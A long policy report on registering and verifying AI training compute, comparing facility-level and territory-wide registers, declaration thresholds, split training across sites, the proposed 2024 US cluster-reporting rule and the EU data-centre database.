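# Registering and Verifying AI Training Compute: Individual Data Centres or Whole Territories

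## What compute registers count and what verification has to prove

A compute register is a list of hardware that owners have reported to an authority because it is powerful enough to train large AI models. Governments could use one to limit such training, oversee it, or just learn about it in advance. They can draw it up in two ways. A facility-level register covers individual data centres or clusters above a set size, each declared by its owner or operator. A jurisdiction-wide account tries to cover every AI chip in a territory, including chips outside listed data centres. How much a government can conclude from either depends on how well someone has checked it, and on whether they also looked in places that nobody reported.

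### From chips to a training run

Training a large model means repeatedly adjusting billions of numerical settings using a large body of data. The work is almost all multiplication and addition, and developers spread it across AI chips, which are processors built for parallel arithmetic, such as the H100 from the American company Nvidia. FLOP is the number of arithmetic operations in a training run, and FLOP/s is the number that hardware performs per second. Nvidia rates the H100 at about 10^15 FLOP/s for the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. Because chips differ widely in computing power, analysts count them in H100-equivalents, so a chip twice as powerful as an H100 counts as two.

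Chips spend part of their time waiting for data and for each other. Suppose a developer gets 40% of the rated speed, a plausible figure for a well-run job, and wants to perform 10^26 FLOP. Then:

training time = total FLOP ÷ (number of chips × FLOP/s per chip × share of rated speed)

A training run of 10^26 operations on 10,000 H100s would take 10^26 ÷ (10^4 × 10^15 × 0.4) = 2.5 × 10^7 seconds, or about 290 days. The same run would take 29 days on 100,000 chips and nearly eight years on 1,000, by which time the model would be obsolete.

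A developer who wants a competitive model needs many chips at once. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the American research organisation RAND, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) call a use of compute "large-scale" if it amounts to what thousands of high-end AI chips can do over several months. They add that a practical scheme might set its threshold far higher, since leading developers were already close to using hundreds of thousands of chips in early 2025.

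The chips also have to exchange intermediate results throughout the run. A cluster is a set of AI chips networked closely enough to work on one training run, and a data centre is a facility that houses one or more clusters. An H100 can draw about 700 watts, so 100,000 of them need 70 megawatts, not counting networking and cooling. Nearly all of that power turns into heat that the operator must remove. A cluster that size needs a grid connection or its own power plant. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, an essay on arms control and AI, calls a large frontier run "a reasonably visible industrial event", one that can leave evidence before the model is complete.

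Data and algorithms, the other two main ingredients of a model, are much harder to observe than compute. *Verification for International AI Governance*, an Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, points out that a state would find it extremely difficult to show that it had not copied a dataset, and that governing algorithms would mean controlling the people who know them. Chips, by contrast, are physical objects with a location. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's brief *Verification of Frontier AI* makes the same case, describing compute as necessary, detectable, excludable (a supplier can withhold a chip, while anyone can copy a file), quantifiable and concentrated. According to the brief, a single company, TSMC, manufactures about 90% of the most advanced AI chips. This concentration matters most for a jurisdiction-wide account, because compiling one requires some idea of how many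 chips exist before tracing where they went.

Harack and colleagues deliberately assume that developers will be able to spread training over many distant sites with little loss of efficiency. If so, a scheme that watches only very large buildings would not be enough. Compute is also a stand-in for what governments worry about, which is what the models can do. Daley observes that better algorithms let a developer get more from the same number of operations, and that reasoning models can gain new abilities from extra computation when they are used, with no new training run to declare. He still defends monitoring training compute in the near term as a feasible warning sign, but expects what is monitored to change with the technology.

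### Declaring and checking

A register is a set of declarations, and verification means checking whether to believe them. A government can pass a reporting law and receive a full set of forms, yet learn only what the owners chose to write down. The UN Scientific Advisory Board states that self-reporting does not replace outside oversight.

Baker and colleagues distinguish declarations of ownership, which cover who holds a large cluster or a large but scattered quantity of chips, from declarations of use, which cover what the owner or its customers ran on those chips, including the model, the data and the training code. Declarations of use contain an AI company's core secrets, so Baker and colleagues would have owners submit them only through technology that lets an inspector confirm a claim without seeing the underlying material. Declarations of ownership are less sensitive, though they concede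 that an adversary could use a list of data centres to pick military targets. These declarations could take the form of a registry of individual chips, which Baker and colleagues think would make verification easier but do not consider strictly necessary.

Verifiers have to establish both correctness, meaning that what the owners have declared is true, and completeness, meaning that they have declared everything they should have.

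Suppose a country's register lists twelve data centres, which together hold 300,000 H100-equivalents. Inspectors visit all twelve, count the chips and find every entry correct. But an undeclared thirteenth building holds another 20,000, about 6% of the country's total. At the speeds assumed above, those 20,000 chips could finish a training run of 10^26 FLOP in about 145 days, and recounting the chips in the twelve declared buildings would not reveal it.

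Now suppose the authority also knows, from sound import and production records, that the country should contain 320,000 H100-equivalents, which is 20,000 more than inspectors have found in declared places. This gap between the chips a territory should contain and those found in declared places is unaccounted-for compute. The authority now knows how much is missing, but not where the chips are, or whether they are in one hall, spread across a hundred offices or broken in a warehouse.

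Harack and colleagues explain that completeness is the harder of the two because a state can't show an inspector that it has no other buildings beyond those it has declared. The finite supply of chips helps, since the more chips a state can account for in declared activities, the fewer remain for undeclared ones. They caution that secret chip production would make an account built on known chips misleading. Even then, they argue, the money and skilled staff a country puts into known production are unavailable for secret production, so an outsider may be able to estimate roughly how large the error could be.

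### Four claims to verify

Baker and colleagues turn these ideas into a framework. They call the party under scrutiny the Prover, which may be a company or a government, and the party that checks it the Verifier. Their starting point is a simple split. If every declared large-scale use of compute follows the rules, and there are no undeclared large-scale uses, then all large-scale uses follow the rules. Each half divides again, which gives four claims:

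| Claim | What the Verifier must establish | How it could be false |
|---|---|---|
| 1.A | Declared uses took place as the Prover described them | The real training run differs from the one on the form |
| 1.B | Declared uses have the properties that the rules require | The Prover declares honestly but lacks a required approval, or used prohibited data |
| 2.A | Declared clusters had no other large-scale uses | The chips are on the register, but part of their work is not |
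| 2.B | There are no undeclared large clusters, and no large scattered collections of chips that could serve for violations | The chips never appeared on the register |

Claims 1.A and 1.B together establish that declared uses comply. Claim 2.A establishes that reporting is complete at sites the Verifier already knows about. It is needed because an operator can declare every chip in a building and still report only half of what the chips did. Claim 2.B covers the thirteenth building, as well as an undeclared second cluster inside a listed data centre. To allow for that second case, Baker and colleagues use "cluster" for the equipment and "data centre" for the facility around it.

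An inspectorate that visits listed sites can make progress on the first three claims and the part of 2.B that concerns extra equipment inside those sites. It cannot check the rest of 2.B without another source of information, such as a count of all the chips in the territory or evidence from intelligence agencies and whistleblowers.

Strong checks on one claim mostly do not make up for weak checks on another. A Prover who wants to cheat needs only one way to do it and will prefer the one with the lowest risk of detection, so the framework treats a scheme as about as strong as its weakest part. If a Verifier would catch a violation of 1.A, 1.B or 2.A nine times in ten, but would find a hidden cluster only two times in ten, the scheme's overall chance of catching a cheating Prover is close to two in ten, even if the other three detection rates rise to 99%.

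Baker and colleagues add two caveats to this rule. A hidden cluster may cost so much that a violator accepts a higher risk of detection elsewhere. A Prover might also commit several violations that are each below the reporting size but large in total, such as some unreported work in a listed data centre and some in an unlisted one. To address the second problem, they propose a safety margin, such as setting the threshold for each claim at half the level the overall rule is meant to catch.

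Under this framework, a state might verify beyond doubt that a model took fewer than a given number of operations to train, but the model might still be dangerous, which is a limit that inspection cannot fix. Baker and colleagues leave open the separate question of whether a technical rule serves its purpose.

### Who would use such a scheme

A domestic regulator mostly wants to know who is training large models on its territory and whether they have met their legal duties. Unlike a foreign inspector, it can license, fine and demand documents. The UN Scientific Advisory Board describes an arrangement that would suit such a regulator, in which a developer notifies its host government, or a designated international body, before training a highly capable model. The company renting out the computing power confirms the notification before granting access. If the developer owns its chips, there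 is no provider to make this check, and the regulator depends on the register of owners being complete.

An export-control authority allows or refuses the sale of particular chips to particular buyers, so it needs to know where those chips are now and who is using them, possibly from another country. On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those in overseas data centres where Chinese customers rent computing power, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. A list of buildings and their owners would not tell the department who those customers are. Baker and colleagues suggest that sellers could benefit from verification, because an exporting state that could verify how a customer uses its chips might not need to ban sales to whole countries. But an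 exporter's records cover only what it exported. The same news report quotes the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, on how few of Nvidia's H200 chips Chinese buyers were ordering while China built its own supply. The more of its own chips a country makes, the smaller the share of its compute that foreign sales records can cover.

The treaty partner has the hardest task, because the government that signs the declarations may itself be hiding something. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) distinguishes two violations that such a partner would want to detect, unauthorised training and unauthorised data centres. These correspond roughly to misuse of known compute and the existence of unknown compute. Daley considers a demanding hypothetical case in which the United States and China agree to declare in advance any training run above a set amount of computation. A joint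 secretariat compares records of chip use with chip inventories and asks for access when the two do not match. Daley argues that detection must also be timely, because a partner that learns of a forbidden run only after the developer has trained and copied the model has had no warning.

How sure the partner must be is partly a political question. Daley asks how large an undeclared run the scheme has to detect, with what probability and how quickly. Engineers can inform the answers but cannot settle them. He recalls the nuclear test-ban talks of early 1963, when Moscow offered three on-site inspections a year and Washington wanted seven. Both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt to tolerate. A domestic regulator can accept a register that misses something and correct it next year, but a state that has held back its own AI programme in return for a promise may not be willing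 to take that risk.

### US-China talks in late 2026

No such treaty exists. The May 2026 summit in Beijing led to official US-China talks on AI safety, according to the Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. In Washington in September, Presidents Trump and Xi set up a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using Trump's preferred term for AI, and agreed to open a channel for reporting incidents, according to a White House fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) reports that the channel was not yet operating in mid-November. After the presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump announced "joint guardrails" on AI, but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) gives no details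 of their content, timing or application. Bessent said the two leaders had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that this understanding appeared in no written statement, and Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) reports that neither side has explained how it will work.

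The public accounts of these meetings mention no obligation for either country to declare a data centre, a stock of chips or a training run. Researchers have gone further than the governments. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), published on 24 November, examines how the two countries could turn shared safety goals into claims that each can check. It concludes that the available methods vary in maturity and need more testing. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December, according to Sky News Arabia's *الصين ترد على تحذير واشنطن لشركاتها قبيل قمة ميامي* (2026).

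## Deciding what must be declared: units, thresholds and split training runs

The designers of a register have to decide whether each entry describes a chip, a cluster, a building, a campus, a company or a training run. Suppose an AI company owns two neighbouring buildings with 20,000 H100s in each, rents another 20,000 from a cloud provider 500 kilometres away, and trains one model on all 60,000. The unit of registration determines what the authority learns about this project.

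### What one entry describes

If the unit is the building, the authority receives two entries from the AI company and one from the cloud provider, with nothing to connect them. Buildings are practical units because each has an address, a power connection and a responsible operator, and an inspector can visit to check an entry. But an owner can divide one project among several buildings that are each too small to report. A register of campuses makes that harder because the two neighbouring buildings become one entry of 40,000 chips, although the rented chips still appear separately.

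Clusters are closer to what training requires, but it is hard to decide where one ends. Rules tend to set a networking speed and count chips joined by faster links as one cluster. The company in the example would declare one, two or three clusters, depending on the cables between its sites.

A company-wide entry avoids this problem. The AI company would report the 40,000 chips it owns, plus the 20,000 it rents if the rules cover leases, wherever the chips are, so fifty small sites with one owner would count as one large holding. The weak point is the legal definition of an owner, since subsidiaries, joint ventures and state institutes may each count as small owners unless the rules add their holdings together.

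Laws already use the training run as a unit. The EU's AI Act places duties on developers of models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, and California's SB 53 does so above 10^26, according to Rahman's *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026). A run includes all the computation that went into a model, so in principle it makes no difference how many sites did the work. But a run has no fixed location, and an authority usually learns of it only if the developer reports it. A list of runs also doesn't show how much hardware is available for the next one.

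The smallest unit is the chip. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, recommend tracking chips rather than searching for secret data centres. They argue that many data centres may soon be able to work as one, that hidden sites may be hard to detect, and that a narrow supply chain makes chips comparatively easy to follow. But a list of 60,000 serial numbers doesn't show what the chips are doing or whether anyone has connected them. Tracking chips also requires a definition of an AI chip. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, acknowledge that no clear line separates AI chips from other advanced chips, and count operations per second instead.

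A scheme can combine units. The US executive order on AI in force from October 2023 to January 2025 required reports on both training runs above 10^26 FLOP and very large clusters, so a developer that did not report a run might still have had to declare the hardware.

### Four thresholds in the same unit

The declaration threshold is the size above which owners must report. Existing and proposed thresholds use different units, which makes it hard to see how far apart they are.

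The lowest threshold comes from the draft treaty by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that wants to halt the development of superintelligence. The EU's Energy Efficiency Directive, which collects data on energy use, starts at 500 kilowatts of installed computing equipment. A US Senate bill, S.5054, would start at 25 megawatts of power demand, even for sites unrelated to AI, according to the law firm King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026). The highest threshold is in the reporting rule the US Commerce Department proposed in 2024 under the executive order.

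| Scheme | Threshold as written | Approximate number of H100s | Time for that many H100s to perform 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft agreement (2025) | More than 16 H100-equivalents that share a site, have links above 25 Gbit/s or work together over a network | 16 | 400 years |
| EU Energy Efficiency Directive | 500 kW | 385 | 16 years |
| US Senate bill S.5054 (2026) | 25 MW | 19,000 | 4 months |
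| US reporting rule (proposed 2024) | 10^20 operations per second, with links above 300 Gbit/s | 101,000 | 23 days |

The last column assumes 10^15 FLOP/s per chip and 50% of rated speed.

The number of chips needed to reach a given number of operations per second depends on the numerical precision, because a chip works faster on shorter numbers. The table uses 16-bit arithmetic, at which Scher and colleagues rate an H100 at 990 trillion operations per second. At 8 bits the H100 is twice as fast, and about 50,500 of them would reach 10^20. If a rule doesn't specify the precision, the number of chips that meets its threshold is therefore uncertain by a factor of two. The MIRI draft avoids this by multiplying speed by the length of the numbers in bits. An H100 scores 990 × 16 = 15,840 at 16 bits and 1,980 × 8 = 15,840 at 8 bits, so the choice of precision doesn't affect its score.

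The two power thresholds need a different conversion. A server with eight H100s draws about 10 kilowatts including its processors and fans, or 1.3 kilowatts per chip. At that rate, the Senate bill's 25 megawatts would power about 19,000 chips, and the EU directive's threshold would power 385. If the 25 megawatts cover the whole site, an extra 20% for cooling and electrical losses reduces the first figure to about 16,000. If the next generation of chips does twice as much computation per watt, a 25 MW site can hold the equivalent of 38,000 H100s. Anyone who sets a threshold in megawatts therefore has to lower it as chips improve, whereas a threshold in FLOP/s continues to measure the same hardware capacity.

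A facility's power use is easy to measure from outside, but it does not reliably show what the facility is used for. The disclosures that King & Spalding list for S.5054 cover water, electricity, backup generators and land use, and a bank would file the same form for its data centre as an AI developer would. The bill also contains a tax provision specific to AI, which applies to facilities that have at least one graphics chip and where at least 20% of the facility serves AI. The bill does not say whether the 20% refers to floor space, chips, power or hours of use.

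An operator could keep 100,000 H100s in one place and remain just below the 2024 US threshold, at the top of the table. Those chips could perform 10^26 FLOP in a little over three weeks. Even a site just under 25 MW could do it in four months. The two high thresholds would give an authority a useful list of the largest facilities, but the authority could not conclude from it that nobody else is able to train a large model.

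### Working through the 16-chip limit

The MIRI figure is low enough to support that claim for any single site. Under the same assumptions, sixteen chips perform 16 × 10^15 × 0.5 = 8 × 10^15 operations per second, so a run of 10^22 FLOP takes 1.25 million seconds, or about two weeks. A run of 10^24 FLOP takes about four years, and one of 5 × 10^26 FLOP, roughly the scale of the largest models of 2025, takes about 2,000 years. Scher and colleagues assume 8-bit arithmetic, which halves these times, to about a week for 10^22 FLOP and two years for 10^24 FLOP.

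The MIRI draft requires monitoring of training runs above 10^22 FLOP and prohibits those above 10^24. The owner of an undeclared 16-chip cluster could therefore reach the first limit quickly but would need great patience to reach the second. How much patience is plausible depends on how fast the technology moves, since a developer who waits can buy better chips, use better methods and raise more money. Rahman applies a formula for the longest run worth starting:

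longest sensible run = 1 ÷ (growth of hardware efficiency + growth of software efficiency + growth of spending)

Hardware efficiency is growing 1.37-fold a year, software efficiency threefold and spending 3.5-fold. As continuous growth rates, these are 0.31, 1.10 and 1.25, which add up to 2.67. The longest sensible run is the reciprocal of that sum, 0.37 years, or about four and a half months. A treaty that slowed all three would raise that limit. With annual growth of 6%, 50% and 3%, Rahman gets 740 days, almost exactly the time that 16 H100s need for 10^24 FLOP at 8 bits. The margin is thinner than it first appears, because a treaty that slows AI also makes slow training more worthwhile.

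Critics of the draft have argued that if the largest existing models took 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train and have not caused a catastrophe, a limit under which such a run would take 2,000 years is much stricter than necessary. Even if better methods cut the required computation tenfold, a cluster of 64 H100s would still need about 50 years to match those models, so on this view 64 would be a safe limit.

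The draft agreement is meant to enforce a much lower threshold than the one in the objection. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* puts the prohibited level at 10^24 FLOP, a five-hundredth of the objection's figure. Using 8-bit arithmetic, 64 chips would reach that level in about six months. Both sides have calculated correctly, but they disagree about how much computation is dangerous. MIRI says that nobody knows, and it chose a low number because of that uncertainty, the strength of current models and the progress in methods it expects before any treaty takes effect. A government satisfied with California's threshold of 10^26 FLOP has no reason to adopt a limit designed for 10^24.

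A low threshold may also be hard to enforce. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably locate sites of around 10,000 H100-equivalents. They are unsure about sites of 1,000, and expect the search to become quite difficult below 100. An authority that set the threshold at 16 would have to rely on sales records and honest owners to register most of the smaller sites.

### How training spreads across sites

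All the times above are for one site working alone. A developer might instead train a single model across many sites, each below the threshold.

Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, distinguish two kinds of split training. In distributed training, one organisation coordinates several distant data centres. In decentralised training, many contributors pool their hardware with no central coordinator. Distributed training is already common practice, and Kryś and colleagues cite OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and Google's Gemini 1.5 as examples. Developers usually split runs this way because it is hard to get several gigawatts of electricity in one place. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* sketches a 10-gigawatt run across a dozen sites spanning thousands of kilometres. Those sites would average more than 800 megawatts each, over thirty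 times the threshold in S.5054, so this kind of splitting does not let a developer avoid registration.

Small sites with ordinary internet connections are a harder problem for both the developer and the regulator. In conventional training across several groups of chips, each group holds a copy of the model, processes its own portion of the data and works out how each of the model's settings, or parameters, should change. The groups then exchange and average these changes before starting the next portion. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that, for a model with 671 billion parameters, one exchange over a typical home connection would take about eight days. The training run requires about 235,000 exchanges, so it would take about 5,000 years.

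Low-communication training reduces this traffic by having the groups exchange less often and send less each time. In DiLoCo, a method that Google DeepMind researchers published in 2023, each group trains its own copy of the model for up to 500 steps before exchanging updates with the others, which cuts the traffic 500-fold. Developers can also round the numbers they send, or send only the largest changes and save the rest for later. However, the copies drift apart between exchanges, so some of the work is lost when the groups average them.

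Epoch AI estimates that going from one group to eight has the same effect as cutting the training computation by a factor of 1.5. If every further eightfold increase adds another factor of 1.5, 10,000 groups (a little over four such increases) would need about six times as much computation as a single cluster for the same result. Epoch AI calls this a naive extrapolation. Rahman notes that the loss shrinks as models get larger, so the true figure could be lower.

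### The largest runs so far

Training runs completed over the internet are still small. INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters that the start-up Prime Intellect trained on chips on different continents in late 2024, took 6 × 10^22 FLOP. Its contributors computed for about 38 minutes at a time and then spent 7 minutes exchanging results, around 16% of the running time. At the end of 2025, Epoch AI put the largest such runs between 6 × 10^22 and 6 × 10^23 FLOP, about a thousandth of the computation used to train the largest conventional models.

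The most informative result of 2026 is Covenant-72B, a model with 72.7 billion parameters trained over the internet on about 20 groups of chips. Training took 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, about 0.1% of the 5 × 10^26 FLOP used in a frontier run. According to Rahman, the groups spent 94.5% of the time computing and compressed their exchanges 146-fold with negligible loss of quality. The model is about as good as Llama 2 70B, which Meta released in 2023. That is a respectable result for training over the internet, but nobody has published a comparison with the same model trained in one cluster, which would be the proper test of how much is lost by training this way.

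The later stages of training are easier to split across sites. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a problem and learns from the ones that succeed. Separate machines can generate these attempts with little communication. Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-2 (2025) used more than 800 groups of chips in this way to improve an existing model with 32 billion parameters.

These projects have been growing about twentyfold a year, against fivefold for frontier training. Epoch AI calculates that if both trends continued, the projects would catch up in about five and a half years. It doubts that they will, because volunteers and start-ups would have to gather an enormous amount of hardware, and it does not expect them to reach the frontier this decade. But a government or large company that already owned the chips would not face that difficulty, and Epoch AI considers frontier-scale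 training over the internet technically feasible. The 0.1% figure mostly reflects how much hardware enthusiasts have assembled, so a treaty partner should not take it as a ceiling on what a state could do.

Even a state would struggle to do this with consumer devices. Plan A, a proposed US-China agreement from a research group called the AI Futures Project, estimates that one frontier run would take 5 to 10% of all the phones and computers in the world. That is hundreds of millions of devices. *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten that defends the plan, concedes that the Chinese government might just be able to enlist that many machines, but not in secret. The largest volunteer computing project so far, the protein simulation network Folding@home, peaked at about 280,000 graphics chips and 4.8 million ordinary processors, according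 to Kryś and colleagues. A threshold therefore does not need to cover laptops at present. The essay adds that this could change if consumer hardware production doubled, which at current growth would happen in the mid-2030s.

### Which thresholds survive splitting

Under the 2024 US rule, a single site could hold 100,000 H100s without being reportable. For no site to be reportable, the same chips would have to be split across six sites under S.5054, about 260 under the EU's 500 kW threshold, and 6,250 under the MIRI limit. If Epoch AI's rule of thumb holds, splitting a training run would multiply the computation needed by about 1.4 for six sites, 3 for 260 and 5.5 for 6,250.

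Even the last of these penalties is not prohibitive. A run that would take 100,000 chips 23 days in one cluster would take them about four months when split across sites. A low threshold mainly makes the run harder to organise and conceal. Someone has to buy, install and maintain equipment at thousands of locations, and every supplier and technician involved could report it. Rahman models training under such restrictions and concludes that a determined, well-funded developer could exceed every existing or proposed training limit using only hardware below the reporting thresholds. The model relies on experiments with at most 16 groups of chips and 16 billion parameters, so its detailed estimates for thousands of sites are uncertain, but Rahman considers the broad finding robust.

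*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) gives the strongest warning about split training. It compares splitting to breaking a large bank deposit into small ones to avoid a report, and warns that frontier training could become harder to detect physically within a decade. Kryś and colleagues are less pessimistic. They point out that low-communication methods change how developers can arrange their chips but do not reduce the number required, and that the losses from splitting, if anything, increase it.

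Because developers can split a training run across sites, thresholds that add up hardware across sites work better. Splitting doesn't affect a company-wide total as long as the rules count affiliated owners together, and it doesn't affect a register of individual chips at all. A threshold in FLOP per training run still legally applies to a split run, but an authority needs some way to learn of the run. Per-building thresholds work only if they are very low. Scher and Thiergart suggest that even sites with about 5,000 chips may need monitoring where the adversary is a well-resourced state.

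Networking conditions work least well as criteria for declaration. Under the 2024 US rule, two groups of 60,000 H100s with a link slower than 300 Gbit/s between them would count as two clusters, both below the threshold, although they could train one model together. The MIRI draft sets the minimum link speed at 25 Gbit/s and also covers chips that work together over any network. That wording would cover the two groups, but an inspector could apply it only if they knew the groups were working together.

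Rahman proposes a second measure for small clusters, the amount of fast memory attached to the chips. Memory limits the size of model a site can hold, and some chips have a lot of it relative to their speed. Rahman would require registration above either 16 H100-equivalents or 1,280 gigabytes, the memory of 16 H100s. Rahman estimates that the change would raise the cost of an illicit 10^25 FLOP run by about half. Ordinary workstations and single eight-chip servers would stay exempt.

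### What lower thresholds cost

Lower thresholds bring in smaller organisations. Sixteen H100s, the MIRI limit, cost about $500,000 in 2025, which is beyond nearly all hobbyists but within reach of a university department or a start-up. Three eight-chip servers in one building would exceed that limit, as would a single rack of Nvidia's newer GB200 system.

The number of declarations may be manageable. Epoch AI counted about 15.7 million H100-equivalents worldwide in late 2025, across Nvidia, Google and Amazon chips. Rodriguez and Cox, in a summary of Plan A, put about 99% of AI-relevant compute in large data centres that owners could declare. The remaining 1% would be about 157,000 H100-equivalents, enough for at most about 9,800 clusters of 16. Power thresholds have no such limit, because they also cover sites without AI chips.

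Intrusion is the larger drawback, and its severity depends on what registration leads to. Under S.5054, fines could reach $50,000 a day for a negligent reporting failure and $100,000 for a knowing one. Such fines could ruin a university laboratory with 24 chips, while a company with a 25 MW site can hire people to avoid them. The MIRI draft would go beyond paperwork by placing every cluster above the limit under monitoring, and it might require owners of small clusters to move their chips into a larger data centre and use them remotely.

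*AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* argues that people exaggerate these burdens. It likens Plan A's rules to those for controlled medicines, under which factories and pharmacies register and accept inspections while most of the public notices nothing. The comparison is fair for chip makers and large data centres, which are few and rich, but less reassuring for small owners. The essay also says the medicine rules lead to extra paperwork, missed prescriptions and occasional shortages.

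Scher and colleagues discuss a staged alternative, in which sites above 100,000 H100-equivalents come under the rules within 10 days, those above 10,000 in the following 30, and smaller ones later. This would let inspectors start with the sites they can find, but it would give a dishonest government more time to move chips elsewhere. A domestic regulator could permanently treat large and small owners differently, asking small owners for a one-page statement of their total holdings and inspecting only large owners.

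## Registering data centres one by one and checking the entries

A facility-level register starts with a form for each site, and it is often unclear who should fill it in. Suppose a property company owns a building where a cloud company runs 24,000 H100s, and an AI developer rents all of them. The property company knows the floor plan, the power supply and its tenant's name. The cloud company knows the chips and the network, and only the developer knows what the chips are computing. The law has to make one of them responsible for the form, most naturally the cloud company, which operates the chips, and require the other two to hand over what they know.

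A useful entry would give the address, a plan of the halls, the legal owner and its parent company, the tenants, the number and model of the chips, their serial numbers, the speed of the network and the site's power capacity. Some of these fields matter mainly because an inspector can check them against each other. At 10 kilowatts per server, 3,000 servers need 30 megawatts of power and about as much cooling, so an entry that lists 3,000 such servers but only 12 megawatts of cooling is wrong somewhere.

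A yearly filing may be enough for details of the building, but chips are added and removed more often, so the operator should also report large deliveries, removals and changes of tenant, preferably in advance. The authority has to decide who may read the entry. If it publishes everything, neighbours and journalists can spot errors, but competitors can see how much compute a company has.

### The US cluster-reporting rule

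President Biden's 2023 Executive Order 14110 on AI required the Commerce Department to find out where very large clusters were and how much computing power each had. In September 2024, the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposed a rule (Federal Register, 2024) that would have made this a routine duty.

Every quarter, a company above the threshold would have emailed BIS a notice of any large training run or new cluster, including those it planned for the next six months. The company would then have had 30 days to answer questions from BIS, 14 days to correct an incomplete answer and seven to clarify an unclear one. BIS expected the rule to cover between zero and 15 companies and to take them 5,000 hours a year in total. With 15 companies, that is about 330 hours each, or two months of one person's time.

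The draft had gaps as a register of hardware. It required BIS to ask how companies trained and protected their models and tested them for danger. It did not require questions about chips, though BIS could have added them. The draft also recorded events more than holdings. Companies had to report acquiring or developing a cluster, and then confirm each quarter that they had nothing new to report. They could stop after seven confirmations. Selling or moving a cluster was not a reportable event, so within two years an entry could have listed a cluster that was no longer there.

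BIS would have kept the answers confidential under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law for securing military supplies. The act also lets the government inspect records and premises, but the draft set no schedule for inspections. BIS would have returned incomplete forms but might not have noticed a complete form with false answers.

Some opponents argued that a law about military supplies did not authorise permanent reporting by a civilian industry. Others worried about trade secrets, and BIS itself called the information extremely sensitive and asked for advice on storing it. In its 2024 platform, the Republican Party promised to repeal the whole order, saying it hindered AI innovation. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before the department had issued a final rule. The order did produce one set of answers, from a compulsory survey that BIS sent to AI developers in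 January 2024.

### The European database

The EU runs a register of data centres under its Energy Efficiency Directive. Operators above the 500-kilowatt threshold report by 15 May each year on the previous calendar year. They file directly to a European database or through a national scheme. Sites that serve only defence or civil protection are exempt.

An entry lists the data centre's owner, operator, municipality, floor area, installed power, energy and water use, and data traffic. It has no field for AI chips. It does include server capacity, but EY, AIT and Borderstep (2025) warn in *Assessment of the energy performance and sustainability* that this measure may be too vague to capture servers built around graphics chips, the servers that matter for AI.

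EY, a consultancy, and the research institutes AIT and Borderstep examined the first reporting round, in 2024, for the European Commission. They counted 770 reporting data centres against an estimated 2,199 in the EU, or 35%. Six member states supplied no usable data. These are the results for the six countries with the most data centres after Italy is set aside, along with the EU total:

| Country | Estimated data centres | Reported | Share |
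|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 456 | 335 | 73% |
| France | 264 | 133 | 50% |
| Netherlands | 192 | 85 | 44% |
| Spain | 165 | 42 | 25% |
| Ireland | 123 | 18 | 15% |
| Sweden | 103 | 7 | 7% |
| EU total | 2,199 | 770 | 35% |

Both numbers used to calculate the 35% are uncertain. Only 608 of the 770 sites reported more than 500 kilowatts. The others were smaller or gave no figure, and without them the rate falls to 28%. The estimate of 2,199 comes largely from a commercial directory that operators join voluntarily, supplemented by industry associations. No member state could say how many data centres it had in total. The Commission therefore can't calculate a precise compliance rate, and a treaty partner trying to find out what was missing would have the same difficulty.

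A rough calculation suggests that the sites that did not report included many large ones. Reporting sites used an average of 19.8 gigawatt-hours a year, or about 15 terawatt-hours in total for those that answered the question. The International Energy Agency puts the EU total for 2024 at 68 terawatt-hours, according to InfoCom's *Η Κομισιόν ενέκρινε κανονισμό για ετικέτες βιωσιμότητας στα κέντρα δεδομένων* (2026). The 35% of sites that reported accounted for less than a quarter of the electricity, although the two figures cover different years.

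Uptime Institute, which certifies and advises data centres, reports that several of the largest cloud companies refused to give their figures to the database or to their landlords, and told landlords not to report buildings where they were the only tenant. The building with 24,000 H100s would be one of these buildings. The companies were concerned about confidentiality. The Commission had assured operators that the database was secure, but the Netherlands had passed a law releasing the data and posted all its 2024 forms online, and operators feared that other countries would do the same. The Green Web Foundation, which collects environmental data on internet companies, knew of no consequences for operators that did not report.

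Other causes were more ordinary. Germany and the Netherlands missed the deadline for passing on their data, Ireland struggled to set up a collection system, and many operators had trouble with the new website. Landlords often lacked figures for their tenants' equipment. Some of these problems should lessen with practice, but refusal by the largest companies is more serious for an AI register because they own so many of the chips.

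Many of the entries contained errors. EY, AIT and Borderstep judged 76.8% of the reporting sites reliable. One of their tests used full-load hours, the time a site would need at full power to use the energy it declared. Some sites came out above 8,760 hours, the number in a year, and others below 50. The average installed power also looks too high. At 17,075 kilowatts per site, the reporting sites would total about 12 gigawatts, roughly the capacity of the entire EU, even though about two-thirds of sites had not reported. The median was only 1,287 kilowatts, so a few entries in the wrong unit could explain the discrepancy.

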